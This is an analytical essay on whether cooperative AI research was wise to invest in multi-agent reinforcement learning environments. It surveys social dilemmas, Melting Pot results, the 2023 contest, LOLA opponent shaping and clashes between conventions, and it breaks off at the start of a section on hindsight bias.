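# Was cooperative AI's investment in multi-agent reinforcement learning environments a sound research strategy?

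## What did cooperative AI researchers bet on?

Cooperative AI is research on helping humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a field of its own. In much of the experimental work around that time, researchers placed small neural networks in simple simulated worlds, let them learn by trial and error, and observed whether they came to cooperate. Language models then overtook this kind of agent. The AI systems whose cooperation matters most in practice today were trained on a huge body of text before they took their first action. Whether the earlier investment was a sound decision depends on what the people who made it could have known at the time, and is a separate question from how it turned out.

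### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward. The agent is a program, usually a neural network. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward, which is often zero. A learning rule then adjusts the network so that it more often picks actions that lead to a higher total of later rewards. Distant rewards count for less in that total. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value.

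A small RL agent, in the sense used here, is a neural network trained from scratch in one environment, with no language pretraining. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), written at the London laboratory DeepMind, used networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Each agent received a colour image of its surroundings, 16 by 21 squares, and chose among eight actions, such as stepping forward or turning left. At first it acted entirely at random. The share of random actions then fell to one in ten, and the rest of the time the agent took the action it estimated would bring the highest long-run reward, correcting its estimates from stored experience. Training ran for 40 million steps.

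Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents in the same environment, where all of them act and usually all of them learn. This makes learning harder because when one agent changes its behavior, the environment the others face changes too, and what they have learned may no longer hold. Leibo and colleagues took the simplest approach. Each of their agents treated the other as a changing part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other was learning.

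### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Suppose five players each decide whether to pay 3 to add 5 to a common pot, which all five share equally. Each contribution returns 1 to every player, so the contributor loses 2, although the group as a whole gains 2. If *k* of the other four contribute, a player ends with *k* − 2 by contributing and *k* by holding back.

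| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Payoff from holding back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A player who holds back gets 2 more in every column. But if all five hold back, they each get nothing, whereas they would each get 2 if they all contributed.

The general conditions, for any number of players, come from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Let C(*n*) be the average payoff of the cooperators when *n* of the *N* players cooperate, and D(*n*) the average payoff of the defectors. Then:

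- Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: C(*N*) > D(0).
- Mutual cooperation beats being exploited: C(*N*) > C(1).
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. With *k* other cooperators, this means D(*k*) > C(*k* + 1) for small *k*, for large *k*, or for both.

In the pot game, these conditions become 2 > 0, 2 > −2, and *k* > *k* − 2 for every *k*, so fear and greed are both present. The notation here differs slightly from that of Hughes and colleagues. They write the exploited cooperator's payoff as the payoff to cooperators when there are no cooperators, which presumably means a lone cooperator. They also write the last condition with equal numbers of cooperators on both sides. The version above compares what a single player would get from each choice, as do the curves they plot.

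Fear and greed can occur separately, as they do in two classic games with the payoffs Leibo and colleagues use. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 3, so exploiting a reliable partner is pointless. But a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0, and two defectors get 1 each, so a player who doubts the partner will defect out of fear. In Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 4, the exploited player gets 1, and two defectors get 0 each, so the only reason to defect is greed. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Credible reassurance about the partner is therefore enough to solve a Stag Hunt but not a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player still gains by exploiting a cooperator.

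All of these games reduce cooperation to one choice. Leibo and colleagues objected that real cooperation extends over time, comes in degrees, and happens when each party only partly knows what the others are doing. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, which is played over many moves in a simulated world and in which cooperating is a learned course of behaviour. Formally, it consists of a game world and two separate sets of policies, one labelled "cooperate" and the other "defect". A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. The payoffs from pitting these policies against each other must satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma.

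Researchers have to assign those labels. In Gathering, one of the two worlds in the 2017 paper, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other, and a player hit twice is removed for a while. The researchers counted frequent use of the beam as defection. They trained one group of policies where apples were plentiful, which produced mild players, and another where apples were scarce, which produced aggressive ones. Then they matched the two groups and entered the rewards in a two-by-two table, which formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. A hunting game called Wolfpack also gave a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same factor encouraged cooperation in one world and discouraged it in the other. This was the argument for using simulated worlds instead of payoff tables, since players could behave in opposite ways in two situations with the same table. The drawback is that whether a simulated world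 counts as a dilemma depends partly on which behaviour the researchers call cooperation.

### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two worlds recur throughout this research, each representing a kind of dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, an individual must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, an individual is tempted to use up something shared for personal gain. Recent papers still use this vocabulary. *SocialJax* (2025) restates the payoff conditions of 2018, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) sorts sequential social dilemmas into these two classes.

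Clean Up is the public goods case. In the version described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), seven players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate, which slows apple growth and, beyond a certain level, stops it. Players can clean the river, but only a little at a time and only directly in front of them, so they must leave the orchard to clean and earn nothing while they do. They can also hit one another with a beam that removes the target for 50 of the episode's 1,000 steps. The original 2018 version had five players, every episode began with the river just past the point at which apples stop growing, and the beam fined the target instead of removing it.

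Commons Harvest has sixteen players. An eaten apple can grow back, with a chance at each step that depends on how many apples remain within two squares. The chance is 0.025 with three or more nearby apples, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one, which means average waits of 40, 200 and 1,000 steps. With no nearby apples, it never grows back. Since an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a patch picked down to a single apple is nearly dead, and a patch picked clean is gone for good. A lone player would have no reason to take the last apple until shortly before the end, but with fifteen others around, a player who spares it may be leaving it for somebody else. Melting Pot also includes variants in which the apples grow in rooms. In the "closed" variant, one player can guard a room, which makes the commons close to private property. In the "partnership" variant, guarding a room takes two players.

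Neither game's rules guarantee a dilemma in the technical sense, so Hughes and colleagues checked for one. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the others a small share of the group's reward. They then varied the number of cooperators and measured what cooperators and defectors earned. The payoff curves met the conditions for a dilemma in both games.

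### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that learn together adapt to one another, so a high score in training may show only that they are used to each other's habits. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, and they have to behave acceptably in either case. Melting Pot is a testbed (a set of simulated environments with rules for training and scoring agents) designed to measure this kind of adaptability.

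Melting Pot tests agents in *scenarios*. Each scenario combines a *substrate*, which is the physical part of a world (the map, the objects and the rules), with a *background population* of co-players that the designers have trained in advance. Scenarios are used only for testing. Researchers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by nearly any method, but the agents never meet the background population before the test and may not learn during it. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding their co-players. The designers rescale it so that the worst agent, usually one that moves at random, gets 0 and the best, usually one trained directly on the test scenario, gets 1.

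Scenarios differ in who is in the majority. In resident mode, the agents under test outnumber the unfamiliar agents, to see whether their conventions survive a few newcomers. In visitor mode, the unfamiliar agents are the majority, and the agents under test have to fit in with conventions they have never seen. A universalisation test fills every place with copies of the same agent. An agent that always leaves the cleaning to others may do well in a mixed group but will do very badly in this test.

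The designers ingeniously used reinforcement learning to make the co-players. Building a new game world by hand is slow, but changing the other players creates a new problem in the same world. The designers chose what each co-player should do and trained it with rewards for matching events in the game. For subtler co-players, they trained several simple behaviours and combined them with a short script. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only if other players are cleaning. The designers tested each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes and discarded any that did not behave as intended.

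Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues announced the first release in *Melting Pot* on 14 July 2021. It had 21 substrates and more than 85 scenarios. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues expanded it to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and added support for games in which players have different roles with different powers. Beyond benchmarking, they wanted to build advanced AI by reverse-engineering human social abilities, and they liked to think of training as a chance for a group of agents to form a civil society with its own norms and institutions.

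Two design decisions in the first Melting Pot matter for the work that followed. First, it left out communication and language, which Leibo and colleagues acknowledged was the largest body of existing research it omitted, though they saw no reason why others could not add it. Second, each agent trained for a billion steps in one small environment, or substrate, and could not in general play another, because the observations and available actions could differ. Researchers still learned a good deal about these agents from the tests, including that they tended to do worse with strangers than with their training partners.

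### The proposal of December 2020

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* began as a draft in August 2019 and was finished for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2020. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, and four of them (Hughes, Leibo, McKee and Graepel) had helped write the 2018 paper with the Cleanup game.

Dafoe and colleagues defined the field broadly, to include cooperation among machines, between machines and people, and among people who use AI tools. They said cooperation needs four things: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and institutions such as norms and laws. They distinguished cooperative AI from AI alignment, which tries to make a machine's preferences match its user's intentions. Cooperative AI takes preferences as given and deals with several parties whose interests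 all count. They also acknowledged possible harms, since the skills that help an agent negotiate can also help it extort, and a group that cooperates well may do so at the expense of outsiders.

None of the ingredients was new, and the authors did not claim they were. They described a research field as "a bet about where productive conversations lie". They bet that computer scientists, economists, biologists and political scientists working on cooperation would get further with a shared vocabulary and problem than they had separately. This bet did not require a particular kind of agent. The commitment to reinforcement learning came from the authors' own background. They called themselves "especially impressed by and immersed in the achievements of deep learning" and reinforcement learning, and from that perspective they asked for training environments in which cooperative skills would be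 necessary for success, nontrivial, learnable and measurable. They added that people who build social tools would see other ways forward.

Their evidence that the subject was neglected came partly from counting citations. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers by whether the players' interests agreed, conflicted or were mixed, then compared how often different fields cited each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. They called the keyword method a rough proxy, and it supports only the modest conclusion that reinforcement learning researchers cited work on pure conflict relatively more than researchers in neighbouring fields did. It doesn't establish how little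 work on mixed motives existed, and even in machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 85 to 90 per cent of multi-agent citations went to papers that the keywords did not class as pure conflict.

A second argument comes from game theory. If games with two players and two choices each are classified only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 of them, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can nearly always gain by working together. Yet the celebrated successes of multi-agent AI were in chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues thought this focus was understandable, because these games have well-defined solutions that are comparatively easy to compute. But an agent that plays only these games has no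 opportunity to learn to cooperate.

Cooperative AI researchers gave three reasons for acting in 2020. First, recent progress in image recognition, language processing and reinforcement learning had made it realistic to study agents that learn. Second, multi-agent reinforcement learning was already turning towards shared-interest games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, and towards mixed-motive subjects such as alliance politics and tax policy. Third, cooperation research is better done early, other things being equal, because cooperation rests on protocols, precedents and norms that become hard to change once many systems depend on them. The third reason is the strongest, but it applies to any AI that people deploy in large numbers, however it works inside, so it is not a reason to study small RL agents rather than something else.

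The case reached a wider audience in May 2021 through a comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel, who had also co-written the earlier paper, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. They argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Much of the argument for a separate field depends on that claim, because dedicated research has less to add if generally capable systems learn to cooperate without it.

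### The foundation and its money

The proposal soon received funding. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a page by Dafoe's research centre, GovAI, the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. The *Nature* comment announced the Cooperative AI Foundation on 4 May 2021. The foundation's first web page named its donor as the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit concerned with the quality of life of future generations and now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation became a company on 30 June 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. Dafoe chaired the board, and Hadfield and Horvitz were among the five founding trustees.

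The Cooperative AI Foundation's current website refers to a "philanthropic endowment", but the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* records no endowment income from 2022 to 2024. It records donations of £2.42 million in 2022, £1.95 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024. The Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) explains that the 2023 sum was one instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. Funding of this kind leaves room to change direction from one year to the next, which has some value in a fast-moving field.

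The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding plans included benchmark environments, scholarships, workshops and a seminar series. But its first major grant was for developing a game theory suited to advanced AI agents. According to the foundation's *Announcements* page, it gave $500,000 to a laboratory under Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the foundation's own donor gave another $3 million. The foundation's recorded spending rose from £91,509 in 2022 to £2.35 million in 2023. That year it approved £1.81 million in new research grants, held a summer school for about 50 newcomers and a retreat for about 30 senior researchers, and ran a contest based on Melting Pot with Google DeepMind and MIT. DeepMind's staff had already built both versions of Melting Pot by then, so the work on environments and the charity's funding were mostly separate investments.

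### Three bets

Cooperative AI researchers bet on a problem, an experimental system and a community. Any of these bets could succeed even if the others failed.

In choosing their problem, cooperative AI researchers bet that mixed-motive cooperation, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, would matter more as AI systems spread, and that mainstream AI research would not solve it. They would lose this bet if AI agents seldom met others with different interests, or if general progress made agents good at cooperating without special effort. The bet did not include any claim about how the agents work.

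Cooperative AI researchers chose small RL agents in simulated worlds as the experimental system for studying their questions. They bet that what they learned would be useful for the agents people eventually deployed. That could mean that the software would still run, the algorithms would still train the new agents, or the ideas would still explain their behavior. Melting Pot measures whether an agent can cope with new partners in a familiar world. The bet required lessons to transfer from one kind of agent to another, which is a much bigger change, and none of Melting Pot's scenarios measures that.

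The bet on a community was that bringing scattered researchers together under one name, with meetings, grants and a shared vocabulary, would produce work that would not otherwise have happened. This bet has the longest horizon. The foundation says it looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, so the end of 2026 is early for a final assessment. The bet is also the least tied to any technology, because people who learned to think about cooperation with one kind of agent can move to another if their habits and funding allow it.

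## What did experiments with small learning agents find?

The most consistent finding was that small RL agents usually learn to defect in social dilemmas when each maximises only its own reward. Researchers spent much of the following years working out why this happens and what prevents it.

### Why selfish learners defect

The clearest demonstration comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) used a version in which two cooperators get −1 each per round, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. Its simplest agents consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended up with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the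 −2 they would get if both always defected.

Game theory alone does not predict this. Because the game repeats, each player can punish or reward the other later, so there are equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone) in which both cooperate. But *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that these equilibria are notoriously hard to reach for learners that simply maximise their own reward.

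A formula from Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explains the problem. Suppose that cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the partner *b*, which is larger. Each player reacts only to the partner's last move, cooperating with probability *p* after cooperation and *q* after defection. The difference *r* = *p* − *q* measures how strongly the player reciprocates. If player 1 now cooperates slightly more often, each extra act costs *c* and brings *r*₂ extra acts of cooperation from player 2, each worth *b*. The net gain per extra act is

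*b* *r*₂ − *c*,

so cooperating more pays only if the partner's reciprocity exceeds *c*/*b*.

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs that fit this formula. Apart from a constant 2 subtracted from every payoff, cooperating takes 1 from the cooperator and gives 2 to the partner, so the threshold is one half. A partner with random habits is on average no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, which makes *r* about zero. Player 1 therefore loses 1 by cooperating and gets nothing back, so its next learning step makes it less cooperative, and the same happens to player 2. Each could make cooperation worthwhile for the other by reciprocating more strongly, but neither learning rule accounts for this, because each agent treats the other as a fixed part of the world.

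Selfish learners can also end up cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 of them, all playing one another, with the threshold at one half. When everyone learned at the same speed, the population ended in permanent defection. When learning speeds varied widely, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases, the learners first stopped forgiving. But in the varied population, slow learners that started out strongly reciprocal were still strongly reciprocal when forgiveness had collapsed, and there were enough of them to make cooperation advantageous. Cooperation can also emerge among Q-learners, which estimate the long-run value of each action. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under several assumptions, they can learn a strategy called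 Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. In the paper's experiments, dropping any one of these assumptions was enough to lose the result.

The simulated worlds added evidence that the environment affects whether agents cooperate. In the 2017 Gathering experiments, Leibo and colleagues found that agents used the beam more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed a rival for longer. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the reward for doing so was larger and when a partner could share in it from farther away. The agents in both games were selfish, and they cooperated more when the rules meant that cooperating increased their own reward.

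### Selfish and prosocial agents in Melting Pot

The largest set of comparable results comes from the baseline experiments published with Melting Pot in 2021. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms: A3C, a well-established general method; V-MPO, a newer method that did very well on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. Each had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. For each algorithm, they trained one group of agents in each of the 21 worlds, then tested it with its training partners and with the unfamiliar background populations.

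The table gives some of the results for V-MPO, which had the best average score. The numbers are the average reward per tested agent per episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt worlds, eight players walk around collecting items that stand for the two choices, then play the matrix game when they meet.

| World and co-players | Selfish | Prosocial | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 | 0.1 |
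| Commons Harvest (open), training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Commons Harvest (open), 2 of 16 players unfamiliar | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Commons Harvest (open), 6 of 16 players unfamiliar | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Commons Harvest (closed), training partners | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent among 7 cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
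| Stag Hunt, training partners | 26.8 | 25.4 | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent among 7 stag hunters | 29.8 | 18.1 | 2.7 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent among 7 hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

In Clean Up, selfish agents earned nothing because none of them cleaned the river. In the open version of Commons Harvest, they earned about half as much as agents that moved at random, because they had become good at picking apples and so sixteen of them destroyed the orchard faster. But in the closed version, where a single player can guard a room, selfish agents earned nearly four times as much as prosocial ones. An agent that keeps others out will get the later harvest itself, so it has a selfish reason to leave the last apples unpicked.

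Prosocial training solved the dilemma in Clean Up and the open orchard when all the agents had trained together, but it was much less robust with strangers. In the open orchard, prosocial agents' average reward fell from 65.7 to 24.5 when two of the sixteen players were unfamiliar bots that harvested unsustainably and often fired their beams. With six such bots, it fell to 13.4, below that of the selfish agents. Leibo and colleagues attributed this kind of drop to overfitting, arguing that prosocial agents learn only to cooperate during training, so defectors can exploit them later.

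That cannot be the whole explanation, because a lone prosocial agent also did badly among seven stag hunters, who were ready to cooperate and posed no threat. The lazy agent problem, which Leibo and colleagues mention as a general difficulty of prosocial training, probably contributed. An agent rewarded with the group's average can score well while others do the work, so it may never learn to do its own part. The low score among unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to be interpreted differently, because an agent scores highest there by exploiting them. By a secondary measure, which counts the co-players' rewards instead, prosocial agents usually left the others better off.

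The universalisation test exposed another weakness. In a world where players have to keep two chemical cycles running, selfish OPRE agents earned 237.9 with their training partners and 1.5 with copies of themselves. They had divided up the work during training, so each had learned only part of it.

Each of these numbers came from a single training run, so they support broad contrasts better than fine rankings. Agapiou and colleagues used three runs per world in the 2022 release, and the order of the algorithms changed. The simplest method, a renamed A3C, moved from last to first. They thought the order changed mainly because V-MPO had a layer that rescales rewards in the first round of tests and the other two algorithms did not. Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones on average, but this time they did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt as well as in Clean Up and open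 Commons Harvest.

Agapiou and colleagues also found that a good normalised score could be misleading. All the algorithms seemed to do well in a game called Coins, but only because the random agent used for comparison did terribly. The researchers watched the agents play and saw that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent cooks. The trained agents performed close to random in several groups of worlds, including the cooking games.

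### The 2023 contest

A public contest then tested whether outside researchers could do better. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation offered $10,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 of computing for teams that lacked it. The organisers chose four worlds: Clean Up, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a territory game, and Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players benefit from all planting the same colour of berry but disagree about which.

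In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents and could test them on 22 public scenarios. 'Twenty-three teams went on to the later phases. For the final ranking, the organisers ran 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios whose co-players the teams had not been able to inspect. The organisers scaled the scores so that 1.0 matched the best earlier baseline, and 8 of the 23 teams exceeded it. However, teams had already received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents in response. The organisers also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

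The winning entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each world instead of learning. It included a standard path-finding algorithm, a way to tell teammates from outsiders, and a routine for avoiding enemy beams. Its creators watched the agents play and fixed weaknesses by hand. Trivedi and colleagues thought this approach worked because each game's rules were easy to understand, and that trained agents might have won in more complicated worlds. Other teams that beat the baselines used learning, often with extra rewards they designed for each world. One added up all the agents' rewards and trained a single team, and another combined reinforcement learning with imitation.

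Teams whose agents scored high tended to leave the background players with little, especially if the agents were hand-written. In one recorded episode of the territory game, two agents from the same team removed the only outsider and then peacefully shared the land. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the distinction between teammates and outsiders, and had not allowed for people writing rules that did. The ranking also averaged results over all the worlds, so the top two teams could win by excelling in a few, despite doing very badly in others. One of the winner's weakest results was in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

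The contest therefore produced better scores but little evidence of better general cooperation. The organisers did learn that rewarding entrants only for their own earnings favours groups that cooperate internally and treat everyone else as an obstacle.

### Learning that takes the other learner into account

The Melting Pot experiments changed what agents were rewarded for, whereas opponent shaping leaves the agents selfish and changes how they learn. An "opponent" here is any other agent. Opponent shaping began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues posted in 2017 and presented at a conference in 2018.

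Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' adjustable parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected long-run rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whatever direction most increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as though θ₂ would stay the same. A LOLA learner climbs a different function:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ means the gradient with respect to θ₂, which is the direction of steepest increase, and η is the size of the step. Δθ₂ is thus the learning step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take next. This step depends on θ₁, because what is best for agent 2 to learn depends on how agent 1 behaves. For a small step,

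V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Foerster and colleagues differentiated this with respect to θ₁, leaving out one term for simplicity, and obtained the direction in which a LOLA agent moves:

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first part is the ordinary selfish step. The second part combines agent 1's gain from a change in agent 2 with agent 1's influence on the direction of that change.

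The formula for reciprocity shows why this can lead to cooperation. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, agent 2 gains 2*r*₁ − 1 from each extra act of cooperation. If agent 1 ignores what its partner does, *r*₁ is 0 and agent 2 loses 1 per act, so it learns to defect. If agent 1 plays something close to tit-for-tat, with *r*₁ = 0.9, agent 2 gains 0.8 and learns to cooperate. Agent 1 benefits in turn. It receives 2 for each extra act and gives back *r*₁ acts at a cost of 1 each, so it gains 2 − *r*₁, which is always positive. It therefore has a selfish reason to reciprocate, but can discover it only by anticipating agent 2's learning. (The full gradients also contain scaling factors, which this sketch ignores.)

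The experiments supported this reasoning. When both agents used LOLA with exact gradients, their play matched tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and their average reward was −1.06, compared with 20.8 per cent and −1.98 for ordinary learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from games they had played, their average reward was −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also tried a grid game with red and blue coins, in which taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point but makes the other player lose 2. Ordinary learners took coins indiscriminately. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, or about 60 per cent if they had to infer the other agent's parameters from its behaviour.

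Switching from ordinary learning to LOLA also raised an agent's own reward, from −1.99 to −1.28 against an ordinary learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. An ordinary learner did better against a LOLA agent than against another ordinary learner, though it earned less than the LOLA agent did. Foerster and colleagues also tested a more sophisticated learner, which assumed that its partner was using LOLA, and it gained nothing extra. They left open whether an adversary that searched more broadly could exploit LOLA.

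Later researchers found serious limits. LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Each may then press ahead, expecting the other to give way. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) analysed this problem mathematically and addressed it partly by restoring the term that Foerster and colleagues had left out. *COLA* (2022) calls the behaviour "arrogant" and replaces the assumption with one that is consistent for both learners. Another line of work, summarised in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), avoids predicting the other agent's next step. A method called M-FOS treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how to influence it. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule and can plan beyond one step. Research was continuing in November 2026, when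 *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) appeared.

### When there is more than one way to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the meaning of cooperation is obvious. Many real negotiations have several agreements that are all better than none, and the parties prefer different ones. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) asked whether algorithms that solve problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma can also solve problems like these negotiations.

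Their simplest example was a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, also known as Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4, while Stravinsky gives equal payoffs and is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, another well-known standard of fairness. Neither player can gain by failing to match, so any failure comes from a clash between conventions rather than a temptation to defect.

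Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA in self-play, where they paired agents from the same training run, and in cross-play, where they paired agents from separate runs. Several of the researchers worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems. The Center described separate runs as a stand-in for AI systems that different companies have trained and deployed.

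In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents cooperated both in self-play and in cross-play, where agents from different training runs were paired, because every run had arrived at compatible behaviour. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents in each run learned to coordinate with their own partners, but some runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Self-play scores did not reveal that agents from different runs would often keep choosing different concerts, which gave both agents lower payoffs than either agreement.

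The researchers then tested a form of tit-for-tat that let them specify the standard of fairness. In an asymmetric version of the coin game, this agent sometimes mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished it. In the worst pairing, one agent maximised the total and the other also penalised inequality. This pairing scored 0.12, where 1 is the best possible score under either standard. When the two players swapped standards, the score was 0.92.

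Giving one agent both standards, and letting it switch when it detected a disagreement, raised the worst score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But an agent that accepts either standard will end up following the one preferred by a partner that accepts only one, so the more easily an agent reaches agreement, the more it can lose to an inflexible partner.

The evidence is strongest for the simple concert game. In the coin game, LOLA produced mostly equal outcomes, and the researchers had to label some runs "utilitarian" based on small differences. They also discarded runs in which neither agent became competent at collecting coins. The central point still holds, because two successful training runs with incompatible conventions are enough to create the problem.

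### Which findings depend on the kind of agent?

Wolfe and Plotkin's formula explains defection by the payoffs and how the agents learn, not by whether they are neural networks or how large they are. Any agent that improves its own reward in small steps and treats its partner as fixed will learn to cooperate less if its partner reciprocates too weakly, and more if its partner reciprocates strongly. The same mechanism should therefore apply to agents that begin with social habits from earlier training, but they may not end up defecting as small learning agents usually do.

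LOLA's basic insight that an agent can gain by considering what its behaviour teaches others is also general. The method itself applies much less widely because it needs a good estimate of another agent's parameters and learning rule.

The clash between conventions depends even less on the technology. If one player is committed to its part of an equilibrium, the other can do no better than play the matching part, however intelligent it is. Greater intelligence may help an agent recognise the other's convention, but it doesn't determine which of them should give way.

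Any agent that learns with a narrow set of partners can overfit to them, but how badly it then does with unfamiliar partners depends on how varied its training was and what it knew beforehand. The size of the performance drops in Melting Pot is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of agents.

Other findings apply mainly to these networks and environments. A rescaling layer was probably enough to change how the algorithms ranked. Three particular methods failed to learn the cooking games from pixels and rewards in a billion steps. The hand-written rules that won in 2023 depended on the games being simple enough for a person to analyse.

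The simplest experiments produced the most general findings. LOLA's clearest result came from agents with five adjustable probabilities, and the clearest failure of cross-play came from a game with two choices per player. Richer environments were most useful when the physical layout changed the incentives, such as when guarded rooms gave selfish agents a reason to conserve apples, and when testing agents with unfamiliar partners revealed faults that did not show in their training scores.

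## Could the rise of language-model agents have been foreseen?

Anyone who judges the choice of small RL agents today knows that language models overtook them, and people who know an outcome tend to overrate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with accounts of little-known historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who had learned how the war ended judged that ending more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to ignore what they had learned.

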